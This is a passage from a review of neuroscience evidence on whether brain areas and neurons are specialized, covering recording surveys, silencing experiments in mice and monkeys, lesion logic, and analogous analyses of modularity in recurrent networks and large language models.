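An earlier study of monkeys, *Gradual progression from sensory to task-related processing in cerebral cortex* (Brincat, Siegel and colleagues, 2018), found that dimensionality decreased step by step from visual areas to intermediate ones and then to the frontal cortex. The researchers recorded from six areas while monkeys sorted stimuli into categories by colour or direction of motion. Activity in the visual areas followed the details of what the monkeys saw. The lateral prefrontal cortex mostly represented the current rule and the stimulus's category.

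The two studies disagree only if dimensionality is a fixed property of an area. The monkeys saw various colours and directions, which a visual area can distinguish, but needed only the category to answer. In the mouse analysis, the image varied only in side and contrast, so the visual cortex had little to represent, while later areas could combine the image with the block type and the mouse's movements. In both cases, dimensionality may depend on how many conditions an area distinguishes, which is the role of *M* in Posani and colleagues' formula.

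The differences in species and method also make a direct comparison risky. Posani and colleagues cite evidence for both high- and low-dimensional activity in sensory areas. The scarcity of groups is therefore the more secure part of their result. Brincat and colleagues' finding does not contradict this scarcity, because a population of neurons can become lower-dimensional towards the prefrontal cortex without dividing into types.

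### What the survey could have missed

The most serious limitation is that the task was simple and the mice had practised it for a long time. Posani and colleagues note that in simulated networks, only complex tasks require distinct groups of units. They also find the scarcity of groups surprising, because theoretical work suggests that separate groups would save energy and connections. But Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist who helped to produce the mouse recordings, gave The Transmitter a reason to expect few groups. She said a less structured brain is easier to organize because its nerve fibres need not find precise targets.

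Whether researchers find groups in the orbitofrontal cortex may depend on the task. Posani and colleagues found no significant groups in the one orbitofrontal region they tested in mice, whereas Hirokawa and colleagues and Hocker and colleagues found groups in rats. The rats had to weigh rewards against each other, which uses the functions researchers usually attribute to this area, while the mice received the same kind of reward for every correct turn. Groups that respond differently to value could easily look alike when value hardly varies. But tasks with more varied rewards do not always reveal groups. The neuroscientist Benjamin Hayden told The Transmitter that in his team's research on risky choices, a diverse population of neurons performed the function that others attribute to a cluster of value cells.

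A more recent experiment suggests that listing the variables a group of prefrontal neurons encodes may not fully describe its role. Life Science Network's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks* (2026) describes a study in which mice heard two tones and reported whether they were the same. Yuma Osako and colleagues found a cluster of prefrontal neurons that held the memory of the first tone while the mouse waited for the second, and then the plan of action. Neurons in the parietal cortex appeared to store only the tone. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) quotes Osako as saying that the same populations perform "the same computation on different kinds of information".

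By the usual definition, those prefrontal neurons are mixed, because they respond to both a tone and an action. Yet they may have a single job, holding information for a short time. The task in Posani and colleagues' survey was unlikely to reveal such a group, because the mice could see the image when they chose and so had little need for this kind of memory. Researchers would still need to show that the prefrontal group is separate from its neighbours, since an analysis can select the neurons that carry a signal most strongly even when they lie on a continuum with the rest. If further tests confirm the group, it would be an example, at the scale of neurons, of Genon and colleagues' idea that one operation can serve many behaviours.

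A neuron's label also depends on which variables researchers test. Vaccari and colleagues warn that a cell that looks selective may turn out to be mixed when tested with more variables. Likewise, the clustering test will treat two groups of neurons as one if they differ only in their response to an unmeasured variable. The survey's regression model used eight variables and explained only about 16 percent of the variance in the average neuron's firing. Some of the rest was probably noise, but some may have reflected thoughts, movements or bodily states that nobody measured.

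Failing to find groups is also weaker evidence than finding them. A type that makes up 5 percent of a region would contribute only two or three neurons to a sample of 50, too few to change the average silhouette score much. The comparison can also produce false positives, because a lopsided cloud may exceed the Gaussian score without having any gaps. Posani and colleagues reduced one risk of false positives by rejecting groups that came mostly from a single recording session.

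The variety of cell types in the cortex is another reason to keep looking for functional groups. These types differ in their genes and shape, and are especially varied among inhibitory neurons, which reduce the firing of other neurons. Posani and colleagues suggest that the types may not correspond to responses in a task, or may lack sharp borders. They cite a study of the mouse visual cortex in which activity varied with a neuron's position on a continuous scale based on 72 genes. The survey did not identify the recorded cells by their genes or by where their fibres went, so it could not test whether known types respond differently. Hirokawa and colleagues' result for cells that project to the striatum suggests that some do.

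It is also unknown whether the findings apply to people. Zhang and colleagues' patient had different neurons for the hand and the shoulder, an exception to random mixing outside the primary sensory areas. Posani and Fusi's team is now working with Ueli Rutishauser's group to find out whether human neurons show the same pattern as mouse neurons. The team also wants to know whether the pattern changes with the task.

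## Does a signal in an area show that the area is needed?

An area can carry a signal without contributing to the behaviour that goes with it. For example, it may receive a copy of a decision made in another area. Yet both defenders of specialized regions and some of their critics treat activity as evidence of what an area does. The defenders cite the strong response of the fusiform face area to faces, and the critics cite the faint activity that a letter task produces in almost every voxel of the brain. To find out whether the brain needs an area for a behaviour, researchers have to interfere with that area.

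### A map of signals across the mouse brain

The widest survey of where signals appear comes from the International Brain Laboratory, whose recordings Posani and colleagues searched for groups of neurons. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes the full data set, which 12 laboratories collected from 139 mice. The researchers inserted 699 Neuropixels probes in a grid covering 279 brain areas, including the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. They report 621,733 neurons, but some of these units combine several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses use 62,857 of them, from 201 regions.

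Mice performed the task described earlier, turning a wheel to centre an image. A wrong turn brought a burst of noise and a two-second delay instead of water. On some trials the image had no contrast, so the mouse could only guess its side from recent trials. The mice chose correctly on 81 percent of all trials and on 59 percent of those with an invisible image.

The researchers looked for each signal in a short window of time. They first trained a decoder on each region's activity, then ran a stricter test on single neurons:

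| Signal | Window | Regions where the decoder found it | Regions where the single-neuron test found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the image | First 100 milliseconds after it appeared | 40 of 201 | 19 of 201 |
| Coming choice, left or right | Last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved | 172 of 201 | 120 of 201 |
| Reward or error | First 200 milliseconds after feedback | 198 of 201 | 193 of 201 |
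| Wheel speed | From 200 milliseconds before the wheel moved to a second after | 163 of 201 | No test |

Mice usually choose the side where they see the image, so the decoder can use activity that reflects only the choice to predict the image's side. The single-neuron test avoids this problem by comparing trials that differ in only one variable, but it can miss a weak signal spread over many cells. A third analysis pooled each region's neurons, controlled for the other variables, and detected the image's side in 104 regions. The share of regions with a stimulus signal ranges from about a tenth to about half, depending on the method. By every method, it was smaller than the share with a choice or feedback signal.

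The nearly universal response to feedback may have little to do with reward itself. Mice lick when water arrives, and during rewards the activity of many regions rose and fell together about ten times a second, closely matching the licking. Angelaki and colleagues think movement is the main influence on this signal. The choice signal is harder to attribute to movement, because it appeared before the wheel moved. It was strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and relatively weak in much of the cortex.

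Angelaki and colleagues conclude that their results rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems supports a given behaviour. Recordings alone cannot justify this conclusion, because a region that only receives a signal about the choice would look the same as one that helps to make it. They acknowledge that researchers have silenced some regions with strong decision signals without much effect on behaviour.

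### How widespread is expectation?

The mice got no cue when the image became more likely to appear on the other side, so they had to infer the change from recent trials. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same laboratory, examines where the brain represents the mouse's expectation about the next image. The researchers calculated the probability an ideal observer would assign to each side based on the images so far, and trained decoders to predict this probability from brain activity in the half-second or so before the next image.

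The decoders succeeded in 73 of 242 regions (30 percent), including early visual areas, motor areas and the frontal cortex. Calcium imaging of the upper surface of the cortex detected the expectation in all 32 regions examined. When the researchers combined the two methods and corrected for the number of regions tested, 58 of the 242 regions (24 percent) remained.

The two papers use different words for similar numbers. Angelaki and colleagues decoded the stimulus from 20 percent of regions and call its representation "more restricted". Findling and colleagues found a representation of expectation in 20 to 30 percent of regions and call it "widespread". They mean that expectation is represented at every level of processing, which is true, but most regions in the electrode recordings showed no significant sign of it.

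The percentages are also not strictly comparable. The 30 percent figure is not corrected for testing many regions, and about 12 of the 242 would pass by chance. But the researchers estimate that reliable detection takes about ten recordings per region, and the median region had six, so they probably missed some. The imaging result may be too high, since some of the light comes from nerve fibres that originate elsewhere. Expectation clearly reaches areas at all levels, but how many areas it reaches is uncertain.

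Findling and colleagues found that the signal predicted which way the mice would turn when the image was invisible, and that it depended on the mice's last five or six choices, as their behaviour did. In 38 percent of the sessions with suitable video, a decoder could predict the expectation from the mouse's body, but neural activity also predicted the part of the expectation that the video did not, so the signal was not just a by-product of posture. These are good reasons to think the signal reflects what the mouse expects. They do not show that every area with the signal affects the choice, because an area that only received a copy of the expectation would give the same results.

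Other surveys differ on how far signals spread. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* (Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues, 2024) found that once mice had learned to report changes in an ambiguous image, small populations of neurons in most brain areas accumulated the visual evidence. *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2024) found a more local pattern when mice judged tones. The auditory cortex represented the sounds, the secondary motor cortex represented the choices, and neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex combined choices with expectations of reward.

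### Silencing a decision area in monkeys

Signals in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, have looked much like a decision being made. When a monkey judges the direction of a moving pattern and answers by looking at one of two targets, many LIP neurons each gradually fire faster as evidence builds up for one of the targets. The motion drives neurons in another area, the middle temporal area (MT). A popular model held that MT supplies the evidence and LIP adds it up.

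Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested the model in two monkeys. They first measured how well each neuron's firing predicted the monkey's choice when the stimulus stayed the same. On this scale, a neuron that fires identically before either choice scores 0.5, and one whose firing always predicts the choice scores 1. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70. They then injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, into either MT or LIP. Recordings from electrodes a millimetre away confirmed that the neurons there had stopped firing.

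Silencing LIP did less harm than silencing MT, even though LIP's activity correlated more strongly with the choice, so correlation was not a guide to importance here. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5 percent. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, it fell by 3.7 percent, which could be due to chance, and the monkeys did not favour either side.

Silencing LIP with the drug did affect a separate task, in which the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets. They chose the target on the affected side about 9 percent less often, and their eyes landed less accurately on that side. LIP therefore contributed to these eye movements, though apparently not to the judgment of motion, with which its activity was strongly correlated.

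Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other areas had taken over for the silenced one and found none, either within a session or across sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side that the silenced hemisphere serves, so that the intact hemisphere could help less. Performance still showed no clear change.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find compensation. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue in four monkeys. Two of the monkeys judged motion, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right on about 60 percent of trials when that target was correct, and on 80 to 100 percent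 when the other target was correct. The bias faded and was almost gone by trial 500, even though the tissue was still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened over successive sessions.

The researchers probably exaggerated the initial bias by choosing sessions in which it was clear. That selection would make the bias drop suddenly after the first 100 trials, but the decline was gradual. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side, so they had apparently recovered only in the task they were practising.

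Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced too little of LIP, so neighbouring neurons could compensate quickly. They also suggest that the moving elements in the earlier display were so easy to see that the monkeys did not need to accumulate evidence. The second suggestion is less convincing because Katz and colleagues also used the moving dots from older studies and again found no impairment.

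The results of the two experiments are closer than they first appear. In the later study, silencing LIP mainly produced a bias against one side, and its effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that losing LIP on one side should produce a bias, because LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both options. This explanation is plausible, but it means that neither study shows that LIP is necessary for weighing motion.

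The location of the stimulus may also matter. Katz and colleagues put a target, rather than the motion, in the part of the visual field that the silenced tissue serves. Neuroscience News' *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* describes a later study in which silencing LIP did impair monkeys' judgments about visual patterns. It attributes the 2016 result to Katz and colleagues having examined only LIP's role in planning movements.

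Some structures below the cortex may be harder to replace. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced one side of monkeys' superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. According to a model fitted to their choices and reaction times, the monkeys then needed 31.9 percent more evidence before choosing the affected side.

### Silencing the mouse cortex site by site

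Researchers can test much of the mouse cortex in one experiment by shining a laser through the skull. The light activates inhibitory neurons, which silence their neighbours within about a millimetre. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex*, Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021) did this at 52 sites while mice turned a wheel towards the clearer of two images, or held it still if there was no image.

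Recordings showed that the mice's visual cortex and secondary motor cortex, part of the frontal lobe, carried signals about the images. Silencing the visual cortex made choices towards the opposite side 35 percent less likely, and silencing the secondary motor cortex made them 22 percent less likely. Before any movement, activity rose over the whole upper surface of the cortex, most of all in the primary motor and touch areas. Silencing either of those areas did not change how often the mice moved, but silencing the motor area reduced the peak speed of their wheel turns by 21 percent.

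So the recordings predicted the effect of silencing for the image signal but not for the signal that preceded movement, even though the latter was stronger and more widespread. The better a decoder could read the image from a site, the more silencing that site biased the choice. The timing supports a causal role for the image signal. Brief pulses of light to the visual cortex impaired performance until about 130 milliseconds after the image appeared, and pulses to the secondary motor cortex did so until about 174 milliseconds. These were roughly the times when the image signal was strongest in each area.

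The laser targeted sites in random order and hit each one on only about 1.4 percent of trials, so the mice had little chance to adapt over hundreds of trials, as the monkeys had. They could still have compensated within a single trial, perhaps with the other hemisphere, because each pulse silenced only one side. Zatka-Haas and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that a signal spread over many areas might survive the loss of any one of them.

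The areas that matter vary from task to task:

- When mice had to compare the strength of touches on their left and right whiskers, *Open source laser-scanning photostimulation for neuroscience with Zapit* reports that only 2 of 17 pairs of sites mattered during the touch. One was the touch area for the whiskers and the other was the anterolateral motor cortex, in the frontal lobe.
- In another whisker task, in which a sound told the mice which rule applied, silencing all but one of the tested regions during the touch reduced licking. *Contextual gating of whisker-evoked responses by frontal cortex supports flexible decision making* gives reductions from 52 percent for the anterolateral motor cortex to 13 percent for the auditory cortex. The exception was the touch area for the forepaw, about a millimetre from the whisker area, so the light had not simply spread everywhere.
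- In a similar task, silencing could have the opposite effect. *Retrosplenial cortex enables context-dependent goal-directed sensorimotor transformation* reports more licking after a whisker touch when the researchers silenced the retrosplenial cortex.
- When mice had to combine sights and sounds, silencing visual, frontal and more lateral sensory areas affected their choices in different ways, according to *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions*.

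An area can also be important when it lacks the signal researchers expected to find there. In the mice that had to combine a remembered colour with the colours of the walls in front of them, very few parietal cortex cells encoded this combination. Yet *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that silencing the parietal cortex was among the most harmful interventions, along with silencing the visual and retrosplenial cortex.

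### Difficulty and past training

Even for one task, whether the brain needs an area can depend on what the animal has learned before. Arlt, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, trained mice to run through a virtual Y-shaped maze, where horizontal or vertical bars on the walls showed which arm held a reward. Mice that had learned only this simple task still chose correctly on 90 percent of trials with the parietal cortex silenced and on 77 percent with the retrosplenial cortex silenced, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

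Other mice learned a harder version, in which the bars disappeared partway through the maze or their meaning switched from time to time. Silencing either area reduced these mice's accuracy to about 55 percent. This fits the common view that the cortex matters more for difficult tasks.

The researchers then moved mice from the harder versions to the simple one. These mice did as well as the others when no area was silenced, so they did not seem to find the task difficult. But they chose correctly on only 67 percent of trials with the parietal cortex silenced, and on 61 or 62 percent with the retrosplenial cortex silenced. Two weeks after the switch, silencing the parietal cortex still had a larger effect on these mice than on the others. Two mice can therefore do the same task equally well while depending on different areas.

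Each group had only four or five mice, but the differences were large and appeared after both kinds of training. It is therefore risky to call an area "necessary for navigation" without saying for which animals. The differences also give some support to Pessoa's view that an area's role can change, although the parietal cortex might perform the same operation in all the mice and have more influence in some.

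### The limits of silencing one area at a time

Suppose that either of two areas can supply a signal that the animal needs. Silencing either one alone will have no effect, so a researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that the brain uses neither. Only silencing both at once will reveal their role. With 52 sites, there are 1,326 pairs to test and more than four quadrillion combinations of any size. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, describes a general result for artificial networks. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit fully grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

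Redundancy and compensation can also be used to explain away every null result, which makes the claim that an area takes part in a decision untestable. These explanations are more useful when they come with a prediction, for example that the animal will struggle in the first hundred trials, or that silencing two areas together will cause an impairment that silencing either one alone does not. Jeurissen and colleagues confirmed a prediction of the first kind. Zatka-Haas and colleagues say that experiments of the second kind are needed to settle whether the movement signals in their mice are redundant.

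### Double dissociations without modules

The evidence for modules needs the same scrutiny. Researchers have often inferred separate systems from double dissociations, such as the one between patients who cannot recognize faces and the patient CK, who could identify faces but not everyday objects. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut showed that damage can produce a double dissociation in a system without a separate module for either ability.

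Plaut studied an artificial network that he and Tim Shallice had built to read words aloud by way of their meanings. One set of units represented a word's letters, and a direct pathway led from these to another set that represented features of its meaning. A further set of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and corrected small errors by pulling a rough pattern towards the nearest familiar meaning. The network used both the direct pathway and the clean-up units for every word.

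Damage to the direct pathway impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up units had the opposite effect. Concrete words had many more features of meaning, so the clean-up units could do more to repair them. This protected concrete words when the direct pathway was faulty, but also made them depend more on the clean-up units. A neuropsychologist who saw only the effects of this damage might have inferred one module for abstract words and another for concrete ones.

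Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same part of the network could have quite different effects, depending on which connections they happened to remove. A researcher who studies single patients and reports the most striking cases may therefore find a dissociation that is partly due to chance.

The network did have two parts with different jobs, as defenders of double dissociations can point out, and the damage revealed a real difference between them. But they were not the parts that the task names suggest. Likewise, CK and people with face-blindness are good evidence that faces and objects do not depend equally on all the same processes, but they do not show by themselves that one of those processes handles only faces. That claim needs other evidence, such as the failure of large searches to find anything that excites the face area as much as faces do.

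### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a device that engineers already understand completely. They used a detailed simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from early home computers and game consoles. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours, removed transistors one at a time, and checked whether each game would still start.

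Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few hundred remained, and some of these were necessary for only one game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a researcher might conclude that one of these transistors is specialized for Donkey Kong. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong and another needed only for Space Invaders would even form a double dissociation.

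No part of the chip is specialized for a game. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and disabling a transistor stops only one game if the others don't need its circuit. If a fourth game were tested, the set of transistors that seem specialized would probably change. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but it would be a mistake to label those transistors by game.

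The comparison has limits because the chip has little of the brain's redundancy and cannot adapt to damage, and Jonas and Kording say that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialization than the chip. They also think that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that removing a larger part, such as the whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of functions. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, makes a similar point. Its neuropsychologist studies computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly finds that the display needs the video card, but still does not know how a computer works.

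These examples count more strongly against some claims about modules than others. Kanwisher, Fedorenko and their colleagues compared a region's response to faces or language with its responses to many other things, which is like trying many more games. A claim based on two or three tasks deserves much less confidence.

### Illusions of localization

Interventions can also tie a function to a part of a network that is not responsible for it. The Transmitter's essay argues that neuroscientists usually credit neurons with a function if silencing or stimulating them changes behaviour in a specific way, and that work on artificial networks has shown this reasoning to be unreliable. Researchers have also changed a network's output in specific ways by altering connections outside the part a localization method had picked out. Being able to control a behaviour from some place is therefore weak evidence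 that the behaviour normally originates there.

This can happen in the brain in several ways. An electric current can activate areas connected to the one it enters. Katz and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study in which stimulating LIP affected monkeys' decisions. Silencing an area may also stop a distant area from working properly by removing its usual input, so Jeurissen and colleagues warn that an impairment does not necessarily show that the silenced tissue itself is involved in the task. *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices* notes that drugs and lesions also act too slowly to show which stage of a task they disrupt. A laser, by contrast, can silence an area for only the fraction of a second being studied.

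The possibility of such illusions does not show that they are common. Evidence from recordings, stimulation and brain damage points to roughly the same part of the temporal lobe for faces. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be misleading in the same direction.

The case for population codes is weaker, because most of the evidence comes from decoding, and an ordinary lesion cannot remove one direction of activity in shared neurons while sparing another. The Transmitter adds that a simplified, low-dimensional description can fit the data it was built from but fail on new data. To show that the brain uses a particular direction, researchers would have to alter activity along that direction alone and predict how the animal's choice will change.

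The table lists what each kind of evidence supports on its own:

| Evidence | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The activity contains information about a variable, or about something correlated with it | Whether any other part of the brain uses the information | Little, since the signal may be weak, sparse or in cells that nobody recorded |
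| Silencing | In these animals and this task, normal performance depends on the area or on others that its silence disrupts | Whether the area does only this job, and what operation it performs | The animal can manage without the area under these conditions, perhaps because other areas compensate |
| Stimulation | Activity that starts in the area can change perception or behaviour | Whether the area normally has this effect, and whether the effect arises there or in connected areas | Little, since the current may be too weak or unlike natural activity |
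| Double dissociation | The two abilities do not depend equally on all the same processes | Whether each ability has a module of its own | Little, since damage rarely follows the boundaries of a system |

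## Do artificial networks develop modules like the brain's?

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial neural network and silence any combination of them, which nobody can do in a brain. They can also train a network with no built-in modules on many tasks and see whether learning alone produces specialized parts.

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose units send signals back to one another over time. Each network learned 20 tasks like those physiologists give monkeys, such as remembering a direction or judging which of two stimuli is stronger. Whether the units specialized depended mainly on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. With softplus, whose output is always positive, the units usually formed clusters, and disabling a cluster impaired only the tasks that shared a certain computation. With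 tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, most units took part about equally in different tasks.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained similar networks on 15 tasks and found that tanh networks have clusters too. These lie along directions that combine many units, so an analysis of one unit at a time misses them. Driscoll and colleagues think that networks keep computations from interfering by giving them perpendicular patterns of activity. Two patterns are perpendicular if their unit-by-unit products add up to zero. If no unit can go below zero, no product can be negative, so perpendicular patterns can't have any active units in common and the two computations need separate units. Units that can go below zero can be shared, as in the perpendicular patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1). This explanation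 may be incomplete, because Yang and colleagues' networks also tended not to form clusters with a version of tanh that never goes below zero.

### Four kinds of task in language models

More recent work looks for specialized neurons in large language models, networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues that borrowed the localizer method from brain imaging. AlKhamissi's team found units selective for language and showed that language tasks depended on them, but got mixed results for reasoning. Han's co-authors include Evelina Fedorenko, who argues that the human brain has a specialized language network.

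Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks in four domains and matched each domain to a network in the human brain. Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. One arithmetic pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A grammar pair contrasts "the keys", which takes "are", with "the key", which takes "is". A physical pair is about whether charcoal and a shiny knife blade absorb or reflect light, and a social pair is about how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. The researchers tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths), and used only pairs for which the model got both answers right.

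They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the answers. "Neuron" here means a hidden unit in the feed-forward part of one of the model's layers. The most direct test would be to replace one neuron's activation with its value from the other version of the problem and see how the answer changes, but each model has between 1.3 million and 2.5 million such neurons. A method called attribution patching approximates the result for all of them at once:

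score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. A neuron whose activation differs greatly between "keys" and "key" scores highly only if that difference also affects the choice between "are" and "is". Han and colleagues measured activations at the last token before the answer, summed each neuron's scores over all problems in a task, and kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 per model.

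The overlap between two tasks was the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups mostly matched the four domains, with a score of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). All four domains had most of their neurons in the same middle and late layers, though language also had many in the early ones.

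For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 12.9 percent means that about 23 percent of each set also belongs to the other, so even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. An overlap of 3.0 percent means that tasks in different domains share about 6 percent of their top neurons, which is small but dozens of times more than two random sets of this size would share.

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and overwrote their activations while the model performed another. Each neuron received the value it would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

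| Domain | Matching brain network | Tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | Multiple-demand network, active in many difficult tasks | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | Intuitive physics network | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | Theory-of-mind network | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

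About two-thirds of the same-domain pairs come from formal reasoning, so it dominates the average. If the four domains are weighted equally, the average drop is about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

Overwriting is also harsher than a lesion, because the new values favor the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting the same neurons to zero lowered accuracy within language by 8.5 points, compared with 19.6 for overwriting, and within formal reasoning by 6.2 points, compared with 32.9. With zeroing, the drops within a domain were still 2.5 to 12 times as large as those outside it, so overwriting did not create the specialization. But the model could evidently keep most of its accuracy without these neurons.

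### The threshold, the domains and GPT-2

The separation between domains depends heavily on how many neurons the researchers include. Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap between them for the top 0.05 percent of neurons, 2.1 times for the top 1 percent and only 1.4 times for the top 5 percent. Some of this decline is inevitable, since larger sets from the same pool share more members by chance, but ablation shows a similar trend. In Qwen2.5-32B, overwriting the top 5 percent of neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 43 points on other tasks in its domain and by almost 17 points on tasks outside it. The models seem to have a few quite specialized neurons and many more that serve several domains.

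Attribution patching may also miss neurons that the domains share. A neuron that behaves identically on both versions of a problem gets a score of zero, even if the model depends on it. For example, a neuron that helps the model read any kind of question would probably not be selected for any task. The method selects neurons that account for the difference between two answers, and these may well be more specialized than the rest.

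Han and colleagues chose the domains in advance. They acknowledge that many of the tasks have not been tested on human brains, so their assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. The sorting algorithm was not given the domains, which provides some protection against bias, but the researchers set it to produce exactly four groups. Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other in ways unrelated to reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, and six of the eight language tasks come from one collection.

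The team checked whether similar wording or meaning in the problems could explain the groups. The best measure of similarity recovered the domains only half as well as neuron overlap did (0.39 compared with 0.78), and tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons after the team controlled for similarity. But these checks did not compare the answers. Many of the formal tasks have numerical answers, so they may share neurons that help to choose between numbers, regardless of the reasoning used. It would also help to include tasks that combine two domains, such as predicting what a shopper who has misread a price expects to pay.

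Another check used GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters. It got both answers right in 77 percent of the language pairs but in only 3 to 9 percent of the pairs in each reasoning domain. Guessing would give 25 percent, but on the reasoning pairs the model usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its neuron overlap separated language from everything else but not the three reasoning domains from each other. Han and colleagues conclude that a model develops the modular organization only if it can solve the tasks.

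The comparison is good evidence that the wording of the tasks alone does not produce the four groups, but weaker evidence that modularity and ability go together. Attribution patching has little to trace when a model gives the same answer to both versions of a problem, so it was unlikely to find groups of reasoning neurons in GPT-2. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and lacks their additional training in following instructions. A better test would follow one model through training to see whether the groups appear as it learns to solve the tasks.

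### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, ask whether a network's functions can be separate even when its units are not specialized. They distinguish three levels of modularity, each less strict than the one before:

- Unit-level modularity: the two functions use different units.
- Orthogonal modularity: the functions occupy separate subspaces after a rotation of the axes of the activity space.
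- Linear modularity: the functions occupy separate subspaces after a general linear map, which may also stretch and skew the space but must be reversible.

Suppose again that two units carry information about motion, *m*, and colour, *c*. If their activities are *m* and *c*, the units are modular. If the activities are *m* + *c* and *m* − *c*, neither unit is specialized, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for motion and one for colour. If the activities are *m* and *m* + *c*, no rotation gives two pure axes, because motion and colour move the activity in directions that are not perpendicular. Subtracting the first activity from the second still isolates colour, so a general linear map can separate motion from colour.

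For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained a map to divide the activity into a subspace for each of two tasks and a remainder. They then ran the network with one subspace set to zero at every step. To measure whether this produced a double dissociation, they used the score

smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop,

counting negative values as zero. For example, suppose that removing the first subspace lowers accuracy by 60 points on the first task and 10 on the second, while removing the second subspace lowers accuracy by 50 points on the second task and 5 on the first. The score is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

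They trained new versions of Yang and colleagues' networks on 11 tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report the stronger of two stimuli. In softplus networks, choosing units gave a score of 0.59, while a rotation gave 0.73 and a general linear map 0.70. In tanh networks, removing the units that seemed specialized gave a score of 0.00 because it damaged the other task too much, while a rotation gave 0.37 and a general linear map 0.47. This causal test supports Driscoll and colleagues' suggestion.

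Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on the task that Mante and colleagues gave monkeys, in which a cue indicates whether to judge motion or colour. Here only the general linear map worked, with a score of about 0.28. The intact networks' accuracy was 87 percent for each judgment. Without the motion subspace, accuracy fell to 51 percent for motion, close to guessing, but only to 84 percent for colour. Without the colour subspace, it was 85 percent for motion and 56 percent for colour. Removing the remainder lowered both to about 72 percent, so neither subspace fully supports its judgment on its own.

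The researchers also used Mante and colleagues' method to find the single directions that best predicted motion and colour in these networks. The directions predicted both well, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Directions that researchers find in brain recordings may be equally dispensable.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

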